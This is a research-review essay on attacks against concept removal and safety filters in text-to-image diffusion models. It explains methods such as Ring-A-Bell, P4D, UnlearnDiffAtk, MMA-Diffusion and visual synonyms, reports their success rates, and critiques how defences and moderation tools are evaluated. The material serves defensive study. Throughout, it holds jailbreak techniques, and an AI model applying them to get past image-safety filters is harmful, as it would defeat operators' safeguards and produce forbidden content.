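Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, aimed at a concept instead of a sentence. They wrote pairs of prompts that were alike except that one contained the concept and the other did not. For each pair they subtracted one embedding from the other, and then they averaged the differences over all N pairs:

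c = (1/N) Σ [E(with concept) − E(without concept)]

The search target is E(p₀) + s·c, where p₀ is an existing prompt and s sets how strongly to add the concept. A genetic algorithm then looks for tokens whose embedding has the smallest squared distance to this target. It alters and recombines candidate strings and keeps those closest to the target.

In the bird example, if two sentences about a garden, one with birds and one without, differ by (0.5, 0.1), and two such sentences about a harbour differ by (0.3, 0.3), the average difference is (0.4, 0.2). Averaging keeps what the pairs share, the birds, and reduces what is specific to gardens or harbours. If "a quiet park" is at (0.1, 0.6), adding this average direction once gives (0.5, 0.8), and the search looks for text near that point. The 2022 study of look-alike characters used similar arithmetic on alphabets.

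Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder, so the researchers could prepare their prompts without access to the model under test. If the prompts worked, the concept removal had probably cut the link between certain words and the picture but left other ways to prompt the same concept.

However, the prompts were not necessarily disguised, because Ring-A-Bell's set A contains the whole vocabulary, including openly sexual words. Hsu and colleagues found that three of the commercial services they tried would have blocked nearly all the unedited prompts because of words such as "nude". So although the attack is a good test of concept removal, it is a poor test of whether a prompt can hide its explicit meaning.

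### Matching the denoiser's predictions

Concept removal often changes the denoiser but not the text encoder. "Bird" then keeps the same embedding, but that embedding no longer produces a bird, so a prompt that matches it perfectly may not produce one either. P4D, the attack in *Prompting4Debugging*, therefore compares the denoiser's behavior.

It needs two models, the original and the one with the concept removed. Both receive the same partly noised picture of a bird, z. The original model also receives the prompt "bird", and the altered model receives a candidate prompt p. The search minimises the squared difference between their noise predictions:

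‖ε_original(z, "bird") − ε_altered(z, p)‖²

If the altered model predicts the same noise with p as the original does with "bird", the two should produce similar pictures.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, do without the original model. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, starts from a picture of the removed subject, which can come from the internet. The program adds known noise ε to the picture to get x, and minimises

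‖ε − ε_altered(x, p)‖²

This works because a denoiser usually predicts noise more accurately when the prompt fits the picture. A denoiser can even classify a picture if one tries several captions and picks the one with the smallest error. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for the text that gives the altered model the smallest error. If a text fits well, the model must still contain some information about the subject it was supposed to forget.

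Both attacks use projected gradient search, which adjusts the token vectors freely and then moves them to the nearest real tokens. Both also require the altered model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran them on harmless subjects that ESD had removed, with 50 prompts for each:

| Removed subject | Ordinary prompts | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 30% | 32% |
| Church | 14% | 56% | 60% |
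| Parachute | 4% | 48% | 54% |
| Tench (a fish) | 2% | 28% | 36% |
| Garbage truck | 2% | 20% | 24% |

UnlearnDiffAtk adds a few tokens in front of the unchanged original prompt. A prompt for a church still contains the word "church", so even the simplest word list would block it. These results are strong evidence that ESD had suppressed the subjects without deleting them, but they don't show whether a prompt can hide its intent from a human reader.

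Chin and colleagues measured how often a removed subject returned when they altered the prompt without any search, a comparison that many later papers lack. On a version of ESD without cars, inserting random tokens brought cars back for 22.7% of prompts, and shuffling the words did so for 22.5%. The two versions of P4D, their search method, reached 34.9% and 40.4%, so random changes alone achieved more than half of P4D's success rate. The search mattered much more for French horns, where random tokens and shuffling reached 18.9% and 14.7%, and the better version of P4D reached 62.6%. Each prompt had three chances to succeed, which raises all these figures.

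The same paper tested Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a defence that steers each picture away from unsafe content as it forms. P4D broke SLD's strictest setting for 25.7% of nudity prompts when the steering was active during both the search and the final test. The figure rose to 41.0% when the team left the steering out of the search and restored it for the final test. The steering had partly kept the search from finding prompts that could break the defence. A failed attack may therefore reflect the limits of the attack more than the safety of the model.

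### Ring-A-Bell's results in 2023

Hsu and colleagues tested 95 I2P prompts that tended to produce nudity, each before and after their search. They generated one picture per prompt and used NudeNet to check it for nudity.

| Model | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 52.63% | 93.68% |
| ESD, nudity removed | 12.63% | 35.79% |
| Stable Diffusion with its output checker | 7.37% | 30.53% |

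With 95 prompts, these percentages correspond to 50 and 89 pictures, 12 and 34, and 7 and 29. ESD cut the attack's success by more than half, but its resistance to ordinary prompts greatly overstated how well it would resist a search.

The output checker stopped 43 of the 50 nude pictures from the original prompts (86%) and 60 of the 89 from the Ring-A-Bell prompts (67%). More pictures got through both because the search produced more nude pictures and because the checker caught a smaller share of them. Ring-A-Bell's objective does not involve the checker, but perhaps the garbled prompts led to odd-looking pictures that matched the checker's stored vectors less well.

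When Hsu and colleagues ran three versions of the search and counted a prompt as successful if any version worked, the success rate on ESD rose from 35.79% to 55.79%.

Hsu and colleagues also tested 250 prompts for violence and used Q16 to judge the images. Success rose from 60.4% to 96.4% on plain Stable Diffusion, but only from 42.4% to 54.0% on ESD and from 16.0% to 19.2% on SLD's strictest setting. The choice of Q16 may have affected these numbers too. Success on ESD was 66% when all the pairs used to find the direction were about blood, and it fell to 54% after the team added pairs about firearms and robbery. They think this is because Q16 recognises blood especially easily. If so, the scores partly reflect how bloody the images were and give less weight to less obvious kinds of violence.

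### The same attacks on newer removal methods

The attacks of 2023 and 2024 became standard tests, and designers of removal methods began to train against them. AdvUnlearn, from 2024, retrains the text encoder on adversarial prompts, but a model that resists known attacks can still be much weaker against a new one. Beerens and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with their own attack, RECORD. With Van Gogh's style removed, RECORD had a success rate of 33.0%, compared with 2.8% for both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. With churches removed, the rates were 57.0% for RECORD, 7.0% for P4D and 1.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk.

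On nudity, RECORD's search added almost nothing against AdvUnlearn. It scored 39.2%, while plain requests without any attack scored 38.4%.

Published results for the older attacks also disagree. Zhang and colleagues reported a 60% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk on churches with ESD, while Beerens and colleagues measured 4.8%, which is below their own figure of 20.2% for ordinary prompts. The most likely reason is the difference in setup. The original experiment kept each prompt and added a few tokens, but the later one had the attack fill a long string of tokens, most of which started out random. The two papers also used different classifiers. Readers can therefore tell little about how hard a test was from the attack's name in a results table.

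The results from 2026 are mixed. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that AdvUnlearn fails to defend against UnlearnDiffAtk, in contrast with the low figures above. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) ran Ring-A-Bell on several models and got success rates from 13% to 83%. It adds that RECE was one of the most resistant methods but was worse at drawing other subjects, a tradeoff that the attack success rate alone doesn't show.

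*FlowErase-RL* (2026) applied all four attacks to FLUX.1 Schnell, a newer generator that adds a second text encoder, T5, to CLIP. Attack success rates ranged from 2.5% to 14.8% against its own removal method and from 30.5% to 71.3% against ESD. For EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, the rate was only 6.7% under one version of Ring-A-Bell but 87.1% under UnlearnDiffAtk, so a method's rank depends on the attack. These percentages compare the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected after removal with the number before it, so they aren't comparable to the 2023 figures. *FlowErase-RL* used a different nudity detector for training than for this test, which makes its results more credible.

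The latest results are less comfortable for most of the older methods. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, removed nudity from SDXL with eight existing methods and one of their own, AVCE, and ran three of the attacks on each. STEREO and AdvUnlearn, both designed to withstand adversarial prompts, did best among the existing methods overall:

| Model | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D |
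|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, nothing removed | 98.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| ESD | 81.3% | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 66.3% | 72.4% | 78.5% |
| STEREO | 64.7% | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| AVCE | 11.8% | 13.5% | 14.6% |

Part of the gap arises because the older methods worked poorly on SDXL even with ordinary prompts. In a parallel experiment, the team removed several everyday objects at once. After ESD, a classifier still recognised the objects in 77.8% of pictures from ordinary prompts, compared with 87.2% for the unaltered model. Ring-A-Bell raised the figure for ESD to 84.7%. By the usual definition, this is an attack success rate of 84.7%, but the search contributed at most about 7 percentage points.

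### Whether a low success rate means the concept is gone

Deng and colleagues also tested the denoiser without relying on prompts. They gave it a partly noised picture that still contained some information about the removed concept, such as a golf ball, and measured whether it restored the concept. Methods that blocked adversarial prompts often failed this test because most removal methods change the parts of the model that connect text to pictures. The rest of the denoiser can still draw a golf ball when something other than text guides it toward one.

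Preventing prompts from producing explicit images may be enough if users can only type prompts. It is less reassuring if anyone can download the model, because users can then supply pictures and embeddings, or retrain it. As long as the model can still generate explicit images, an untried prompt may also produce them, and RECORD found such prompts for AdvUnlearn.

AVCE did far better than the others in the audit, but the test is partly circular because AVCE's designers trained it with the same kind of signals that the audit uses. Deng and colleagues note that their conclusions rest on one auditing method and three attacks. Their criticism of other methods is more convincing than the high score for their own.

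### Old models, automatic judges and garbled text

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Researchers keep using them because the removal methods exist for them and old results provide a comparison. The test prompts have hardly changed either. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) still runs Ring-A-Bell on the same 95 prompts. A fixed set makes methods easier to compare, but after three years designers know exactly what their method will face. Few of these tests are adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

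Reusing old prompts on a new generator can also make the generator look safer than it is. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) found that newer removal methods withstood MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk prompts better than ESD did, but noted that UnlearnDiffAtk prompts transfer poorly between generators. UnlearnDiffAtk fits its tokens to the errors of one denoiser, which may explain the poor transfer. MMA-Diffusion fits its tokens to a text encoder, and its prompts worked on SDXL, whose encoders had learned similar associations.

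Nearly all the success rates above come from automatic scoring. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes, but defend them as a cheap and fair way to judge thousands of pictures. That defence is stronger for comparisons within a paper than for the rates themselves. Rates for churches and French horns are easier to trust than rates for violence, because people are much less likely to disagree about whether a picture contains a church than about whether it is violent.

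The prompts are often garbled. MMA-Diffusion's consist largely of word fragments, stray punctuation and run-together words, and some contain recognisable pieces of the words its list was meant to exclude. This happens because the search optimises only for a close embedding and is constrained only by the list. A person who read such a prompt would notice that something was odd and might guess the subject. Attacks that produce natural-sounding sentences must also make the text read naturally, so success with garbled text doesn't establish how often they can succeed.

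## Ordinary sentences that lead to forbidden pictures

A visual synonym is an ordinary phrase, unlike the garbled prompts from automated searches. It describes something harmless but produces a picture that resembles forbidden content. Suppose a service bans pictures of ducks. "A painted wooden decoy on a pond" describes a piece of carved wood, but hunters use decoys because they look like ducks, so the picture will probably look like a duck too.

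OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes visual synonyms as benign words that people can use to generate content the company would like to moderate. Testers had used them to get such content from early versions of DALL·E 3, and OpenAI concluded that prompt checks need to be backed by other safeguards. Conversely, some prompts flagged as unsafe produced safe pictures. OpenAI had first labelled the training pictures for a new output checker mainly by whether their prompts were safe, so some labels were wrong and made the checker less accurate.

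### Choosing words by their appearance

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Guided Jailbreak Against Text-to-Image Models*, turned the idea into an automatic method, which they published at the AI conference AAAI. They replace each unsafe word u with a phrase s that meets two requirements:

Sim(P(u), P(s)) ≈ 1 and Sim(S(u), S(s)) ≪ 1

Here P stands for how something looks to a person, S for what the words mean, and Sim for similarity, with a maximum of 1. "Mallard" would not work as a replacement for "duck", because it is close in meaning as well as in appearance. The formula is only a guide, because nobody has a measure of P. The team had a language model choose the words.

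The resulting prompts are much more natural than those from gradient searches. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values mean more natural text. These prompts averaged 185, compared with 6,474 for MMA-Diffusion and 33,989 for Ring-A-Bell.

The evidence about the pictures is weaker. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it got past the safety check, whatever the picture showed. On SDXL, all five attacks they compared scored 100%, including Ring-A-Bell, which can use openly sexual words, so a perfect score there isn't evidence that a prompt hides its intent. They also had a captioning model describe each picture and compared the description with the original unsafe prompt. The new method scored about the same as the older attacks, but it is hard to say whether these scores are high or low without scores for the unedited prompts or for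 unrelated pictures, which the researchers don't give. They also report no human ratings of the pictures, a serious gap in the evaluation of a method based on human perception.

The new wording was not always harmless either. GPT-4o flagged 56.2% of the reworded prompts, compared with 87.8% of the originals. Some of the published replacements are milder words for the same thing, such as "questioned" for "harassed", and one sexual prompt contains the word "explicit" after rewording.

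### The two conditions in AEGIS

*AEGIS*, a July 2026 paper from Fudan University and Alibaba, gives a more exact definition. It compares three prompts: an explicit one, a visual synonym and a harmless control worded much like the synonym. In the duck example, these could be "a duck on a pond", "a painted wooden decoy on a pond" and "a painted wooden boat on a pond".

One condition concerns the text. The synonym's embedding must be closer to the control's than to the explicit prompt's, by at least some positive margin δ:

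cos(E(synonym), E(control)) − cos(E(synonym), E(explicit)) ≥ δ

The other condition is that the picture must differ from the control's picture and be closer to the explicit prompt's. *AEGIS* states this condition in words and sets no threshold for it.

Suppose the decoy's embedding is (1, 0), the boat's is (0.96, −0.28) and the duck's is (0.6, 0.8), all invented vectors of length 1. The decoy scores 0.96 with the boat and 0.6 with the duck, a difference of 0.36, so it meets the text condition for any δ up to 0.36. If its picture also looks more like a duck than a boat, it meets both conditions.

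With embedding matching, as in MMA-Diffusion, the encoder's output already contains the unsafe meaning. A visual synonym that meets the text condition instead has an embedding similar to that of a harmless sentence, and the resemblance to forbidden content appears only as the picture forms.

However, the text condition is weaker than *AEGIS* implies when it describes visual synonyms as "semantically orthogonal" to forbidden concepts. Orthogonality would mean a cosine similarity of zero, but the decoy passes with a similarity of 0.6 to the duck. A filter that blocked everything above 0.5 would catch the decoy and allow the boat, which scores only 0.35. The choice of control also matters, because a control that differs from the synonym by a single word will probably have a similar embedding for that reason alone. The paper reports no measured value of δ, so it does not establish how harmless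 the embeddings of its test prompts were.

These sentences may not have been entirely harmless. CLIP learned from captions and pictures together, so it may already associate a decoy with ducks. *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that text encoders trained like CLIP were worse at general language tasks than encoders trained on text alone, but had a particular ability to link words with sights, which the paper calls "synesthesia". *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) likewise found that training with pictures helped on text tasks that depend on how things look, such as knowing that the ocean is blue. A phrase chosen for its visual associations may therefore hide its subject better from a filter trained on text alone than from CLIP.

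One result in *AEGIS* supports this doubt. A classifier judged 65% of the pictures that unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the paper's violent visual synonyms unsafe. Three defences that work mainly on the text embedding cut this to between 5% and 11%. The embeddings therefore probably contained some trace of violence, unless the defences also changed many harmless prompts.

### The test prompts

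The researchers made their visual synonyms with Huang and colleagues' method. They gave a language model prompts for violence and nudity, and it replaced only the words it identified as unsafe. This produced 121 test prompts for violence and 89 for nudity. The unchanged words could still describe the original scene, and one violence prompt printed in the paper still openly mentions an injured person.

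On unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 98% of the nudity prompts produced a picture counted as unsafe. That figure overstates how many pictures showed nudity, because the researchers set NudeNet to count exposed feet, armpits and bellies as well as sexual body parts. A picture of someone in a sleeveless top could have counted as a success. Feet, armpits and bellies made up 130 of the 252 detections. Another 97 were of exposed female breasts, so a good many of the pictures probably did show nudity.

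### How the picture changes during denoising

To follow a picture as it forms, *AEGIS* compares what happens inside the denoiser with what happens when it draws an openly unsafe reference. The researchers wrote one short reference prompt for violence and one for nudity. For each layer l and step t, they computed

S = cos(h(prompt), h(reference))

where h is the layer's output at that step. They then rescaled the results so that harmless prompts were always at 0 and explicit prompts at 1.

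Visual synonyms began close to 0. In the intermediate steps, they moved away from the harmless prompts towards the explicit ones. The text embeddings are the same at every step, so the change must come from the half-finished picture. In the duck example, a decoy and a boat may both start as a vague shape on water, and the decoy gets its head, bill and painted feathers only later.

This fits the claim that the forbidden content emerges during generation. But pictures that look alike when finished probably come from similar activity in the later steps, so some rise in similarity was to be expected. The informative part is the low similarity at the start.

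The rescaling makes the low start harder to interpret. Suppose that at one step the harmless prompts have a similarity of 0.50 to the reference, the explicit prompts 0.60 and the synonyms 0.58. The synonyms are then at 0.8 on the new scale. They would also be at 0.8 if the three values were 0.500, 0.510 and 0.508, although the three groups would then be nearly identical. The rescaled curve shows where the synonyms fall between the other two groups but not how far apart those groups are.

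The reference prompt for violence described a bloody scene, so the measure also favours bloody violence and may miss a picture of a threat or a beating. Using several references with different wording would have shown how much the wording affects the curve.

*DTVI* (2026), which proposes another defence, explains a gradual change differently. Some unsafe meaning remains in the text embedding even after a defence has cleaned it, and cross-attention passes that meaning to the picture at every step, so many small effects add up. If visual synonyms work in the same way, their embeddings are slightly unsafe from the start. Both accounts predict a curve that rises during denoising. Removing every trace of the forbidden subject from the embedding would help to tell them apart, because the picture should then become harmless under *DTVI*'s account but not under *AEGIS*'s. Text-embedding defences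 have succeeded against violent synonyms, which somewhat favours *DTVI*'s account.

### Which attention heads respond

An attention layer contains several attention heads, parallel units that each select and combine information differently. The layer's output is the sum of their contributions, so researchers can compare each head's contribution with its contribution for the reference prompt.

*AEGIS* used these comparisons to find the heads most associated with unsafe pictures. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts from the similarity scores whether a prompt is unsafe or harmless. They added a lasso penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. For each category, they trained the regression on 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts, first on whole layers and then on the heads within the highest-scoring layers.

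The large weights appeared in early layers for explicit prompts but were concentrated in later cross-attention layers for visual synonyms. Cross-attention layers bring information from the text into the picture. For violence, about 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total weight.

The researchers then compared the five highest-ranked heads with five random ones. They mixed visual synonyms with harmless prompts, and for each head took the 20 pictures for which its contribution came closest to the reference. This gave 100 peak activations for each group of heads. They repeated the test with explicit prompts in place of the synonyms. The table shows how many of each 100 came from unsafe pictures.

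| Unsafe prompts in the mixture | Top five heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Visual synonyms, violence | 96 | 19 |
| Visual synonyms, nudity | 100 | 9 |
| Explicit prompts, violence | 100 | 56 |
| Explicit prompts, nudity | 100 | 63 |

The researchers selected the heads using visual synonyms, so the heads' perfect scores on explicit prompts are good evidence that the two kinds of prompt have something in common inside the denoiser. Attention maps, which show the parts of the picture a head responds to, support the same conclusion. The top heads concentrated on the blood or exposed skin, while random heads concentrated on the background. But the maps cover only two top heads and two random ones per category, and the nudity maps came from an openly explicit prompt, so those maps provide no evidence about visual synonyms.

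*AEGIS* attributes the random heads' higher scores on explicit prompts to broader activity in the network. The relative sizes of the prompt groups may be a simpler explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers used 300 explicit prompts per category and 200 harmless ones. If they used the same sets here, 60% of the pictures came from explicit prompts, so a head that did not distinguish between explicit and harmless prompts would score about 60. The random heads scored 56 and 63.

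The researchers also probably counted every picture from an unsafe prompt as "unsafe", whatever it showed. The paper's classifier judged only 13% of the pictures from explicit violence prompts unsafe, and random heads could hardly have scored 56 if the researchers had counted only the pictures it flagged.

If so, the top heads are very good at separating two groups of prompts, but those groups may differ in more than violence. GPT-4o wrote the harmless prompts as general descriptions, not as the closely matched controls described in the paper's definition. If the violent prompts contained more people or darker scenes, a head that responded to people or darkness would also have scored well. Matched controls would rule this out because they would differ from the violent prompts only in the violence.

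### Whether these heads cause the unsafe picture

A regression weight measures how useful a head is for prediction, not how much the head affects the picture. The lasso is designed to select few heads, so if several carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the others. A head with a weight of zero may therefore still contribute to the picture. The researchers also searched for heads only in the highest-scoring 5% of layers, so the 70% is a share of the weight among those candidates, not a share of the forbidden content in the picture.

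Testing whether a head matters requires changing it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the simplest way, which is to remove the head and measure the difference. *AEGIS* intervenes by pushing the selected heads away from the reference during generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this defence eliminated nearly all the unsafe pictures from visual synonyms and hardly changed the quality of ordinary pictures.

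This shows that changing the output of these heads can stop the unsafe pictures, but not that the heads normally produce them. At full strength, the push is 4.5 times the size of the head's own output for violence and 6 times for nudity. An opposing signal that large could suppress content from elsewhere in the network.

The comparison with random heads also does not settle whether *AEGIS* found the right heads, though the paper takes it as confirmation. Pushing random heads stopped the unsafe pictures too, but it ruined the harmless ones. FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones (lower is better), rose from about 69 to 260 for nudity and from about 67 to 549 for violence.

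The push's design alone may explain the damage. The push reaches full strength once a head's cosine similarity to the reference is 0.01. The regression had picked heads that separated harmless prompts from unsafe ones, so with those heads the push would rarely have been strong on harmless prompts. A random head may exceed 0.01 on almost any prompt, in which case the push would distort almost every picture. The result confirms that the selected heads are good detectors, but it is weaker evidence that the forbidden content enters through them.

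*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about pictures, says a clean causal test requires an intervention, a comparison that cancels out the intervention's side effects, and many random draws of heads from similar depths in the network. The peak-activation test in *AEGIS* used only five random heads per category. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) comes closer to this standard in a different type of image generator. It compared attempts to remove a subject by intervening at the 5% of positions with the strongest attention response, the 5% with the weakest, and random positions, averaging the results over 500 prompts. Only intervening at the positions with the strongest response removed the subject effectively without spoiling the background.

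### An attack or a fair reading of the words

If someone asks an image generator for a wooden decoy, a picture of a decoy follows the prompt, even if it looks very much like a duck, but a picture of a live duck taking off from the water does not. A classifier trained to find ducks might flag both pictures.

Huang and colleagues show a picture of a cup of red liquid and three prompts that could have produced it, only one of which mentions blood. They conclude that a viewer could not tell which prompt was used. This suits their purpose because the harmless prompt passes the filter, but it also means that the picture may be innocent.

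The problem is greater for violence than for nudity. Red paint can look like blood, so a picture of it is ambiguous unless the viewer knows what it is meant to show. A realistic picture of a naked person shows nudity whatever the prompt was, although a picture of a mannequin or skin-coloured clothing can still mislead a classifier. The 65% for violent synonyms may therefore include more pictures that fairly show what the prompt describes than the figure for nudity does, but nobody has measured how many. People could judge each picture with and without the prompt, and a large change in their answers would identify the ambiguous ones.

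*AEGIS* itself does not clearly separate attacks from harmless prompts. One of its illustrations treats red paint as an attack and ketchup as harmless, although both look like blood. The paper also tests whether its defence preserves harmless look-alikes such as chopped tomatoes and mannequins, but with only five prompts per category. These prompts differ from visual synonyms mainly in the writer's purpose.

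In 2023, OpenAI classified prompts by the user's intent. It treated a visual synonym as a sign that the user wanted forbidden content, and put innocent prompts that happened to produce suggestive pictures in a separate category. One of its innocent examples described a picnic in a park. The early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally produced suggestive pictures from such prompts, most noticeably when the pictures showed women.

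The distinction is sensible, but a filter cannot apply it to a single sentence. The test prompts in *AEGIS* count as attacks because the researchers derived them from unsafe prompts. An illustrator could write one of these sentences and mean it literally, and the text encoder would give it the same embedding.

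## What human readers and text moderation tools notice

Papers on adversarial prompts often say that people can't recognise the prompts as unsafe, but few test the claim. Wang and colleagues describe such prompts as "challenging for humans to interpret" as unsafe, while *AdvI2I* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls them "discernible to humans". Both papers discuss MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, an attack that replaces a few tokens of an explicit prompt. Neither tests its claim on readers. Wang and colleagues used three human raters, but only to judge the pictures.

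The two claims may be compatible, because a person can notice that a prompt is odd without knowing what it will produce.

### Strange, suggestive and ordinary wording

Readers can see that "uccoisegeljaros" is not an English word, and a moderator could block it as nonsense, but few people would guess that it produces pictures of birds. Millière meant the prompt "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" to produce a picture of a lizard eating a butterfly, and he thought most people would struggle to predict this. He expected readers to do better than chance with blends of English words, such as "happeerful" (happy and cheerful), but he tested neither prediction.

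Other prompts give away part of their meaning. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds "titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo" to "A backpack in a forest" to get a picture of a cabin. The added text is odd, but "cottages" strongly hints at the target. Three people marked whether each of 200 pictures from this kind of attack matched the original caption or the target, but they were not asked what they made of the added words.

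A visual synonym such as "a painted wooden decoy on a pond" sounds natural. To see the problem, a reader would have to picture the scene and notice that the decoy looks like a duck. Asking people whether a prompt sounds natural would therefore show very little about whether they can predict the image.

### Trained raters in a public competition

The most relevant evidence from readers comes from a 2023 competition for prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) collected about 1,500 pairs of prompts and pictures, made with DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Five raters from a pool of 14 professionals trained in safety work assessed each pair. Participants earned points for every rater who called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, so they had reason to make their prompts look harmless.

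Even so, about 48% of the prompts failed to get a "safe" vote from at least three of the five raters. The researchers counted all of these as unsafe, including those on which the raters were split or unsure. They then compared the raters' verdicts with those of several text classifiers:

| Text classifier | Flagged among prompts rated unsafe | Flagged among prompts rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| Group of proprietary classifiers | 31% | 17% |
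| Perspective API | under 1% | 0% |
| Open "inappropriate text" classifier | 61% | 48% |

Perspective API was trained on comments from websites such as Wikipedia, which may explain why it flagged almost no descriptions of pictures. The open classifier flagged far more of the unsafe prompts, but also nearly half of the safe ones.

Quaye and colleagues conclude that people recognise unsafe intent that classifiers miss. The experiment can't fully support this, because the raters judged the picture first and could still see it when they judged the prompt. They found the picture unsafe in about 82% of the pairs with an unsafe prompt and 60% of the pairs with a safe one. They may have recognised risky prompts from the wording, or an unpleasant picture may have made them more suspicious of the wording.

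In about 31% of all pairs, the raters called the picture unsafe but the prompt safe, even though they knew what the prompt had produced. Some prompts evidently read as harmless even to trained people. But participants reported using no particular attack in half of their submissions, so many of the unsafe pictures may have been accidents rather than the result of hidden intent.

*Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) tested human readers on a different kind of attack, which aimed to fool a classifier while people still understood the text. In the test, 34 students and researchers labeled original and altered texts, and 94% gave both versions the same label. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the altered texts 3.2 for naturalness and grammar, compared with 3.5 for the originals. An adversarial image prompt is supposed to hide its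 meaning from people, so high agreement would count against it. A suitable test would show readers the prompts without pictures, mixed with harmless ones, and ask what they expected to see. Research on unsafe pictures seems to lack such a test.

### Measures that stand in for readers

Researchers often use an automated measure instead of human judgment. The simplest is a check for banned words. In *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) looked for prompts in I2P, the collection of real users' prompts, that seemed benign but produced inappropriate pictures. A list of 800 words banned by the image generator Midjourney blocked 34% of the collection. From the rest, they kept about 1,100 prompts that were at least 50% likely to produce an inappropriate picture. They found misspelled banned words in this set, as well as openly violent terms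 missing from the list, so some of these prompts would not look benign to a person.

Fluency is another common substitute. *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) uses perplexity, which is low for natural text, to assess how stealthy its prompts are. *OrchJail* (2026), which attacks image-generating agents, uses it to assess whether prompts are "fluent and human-readable". But an openly violent sentence in good English can also have low perplexity. *OrchJail* describes its prompts as "closely resembling natural paraphrases of the original intent", so a reader might easily recognise that intent.

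*Unified Prompt Attack* also uses a separate language model's embeddings to measure how similar each adversarial prompt is to the explicit original. Low similarity may help a prompt get past a filter that looks for close matches to known unsafe text, but the prompt could still be explicit, since two explicit sentences can be very different.

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had a language model write openly harmful prompts and used moderation tools to confirm that they were harmful. This is reasonable when the wording is explicit, but a "safe" result for a disguised prompt is much weaker evidence, because the tools may have missed harmful intent that a person would notice.

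### How well moderation tools recognise unsafe prompts

Wang and colleagues tested six tools that read only the text of a prompt. Their attack prompts came from MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell, P4D and JPA, another method that searches for alternative wording. They divided the I2P prompts into "soft" and "hard" by harmfulness. The harmless examples were captions from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The table shows the share of each group that the tools flagged. For the five attacks, it gives the lowest and highest results.

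| Tool | Five attacks | I2P, soft | I2P, hard | Harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 61–70% | 2% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 73–91% | 12% | 22% | 1.2% |
| AWS Comprehend | 72–90% | 15% | 23% | 7.3% |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 0–62% | 6% | 4% | 0.2% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 82–98% | 49% | 58% | 35.3% |
| Detoxify | 73–94% | 22% | 34% | 17.8% |

All six tools flagged at least 82% of another set of prompts, which came from the web forum 4chan and were mostly openly discriminatory or derogatory. The tools can recognise abusive language, but I2P prompts often contain none.

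NSFW-text-classifier, an open model, performed best on the attacks, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless captions. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were attacks, the classifier would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 350 of the other 990, so only about one flag in 40 would be correct. The false alarm rate could be higher in real use, because Wang and colleagues had removed every caption that contained a sensitive word, and a service's users will sometimes have an innocent reason to use such words.

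A tool can catch more unsafe prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so Wang and colleagues also compared the tools at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, OpenAI Moderation caught 50% of all the unsafe prompts in the test, while NSFW-text-classifier caught 29%. The open classifier's high scores in the table apparently result more from a low threshold than from a better ability to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones.

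### Why everyday prompts can be harder to judge

Machine-made prompts often contain clues, such as explicit words or fragments of them. When Zeng and colleagues applied a keyword filter, the success rate fell from 98% to 4% for Ring-A-Bell's prompts and from 100% to zero for MMA-Diffusion's. Real users' prompts may contain no such clues, because the image generator may have learned to associate ordinary words with unsafe images.

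I2P is especially likely to contain prompts whose wording doesn't reveal what their pictures show, because of how researchers built it. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) searched Lexica, a website of pictures made with Stable Diffusion, for 26 words and phrases related to sex, violence, hate and other sensitive subjects, and collected the prompts behind the top 250 pictures for each. Lexica's search used CLIP to compare the search words with the pictures, so a prompt could enter the collection because of how its picture looked, whatever its wording. Perspective API rated only 1.5% of the 4,703 prompts as toxic, but two image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them as inappropriate.

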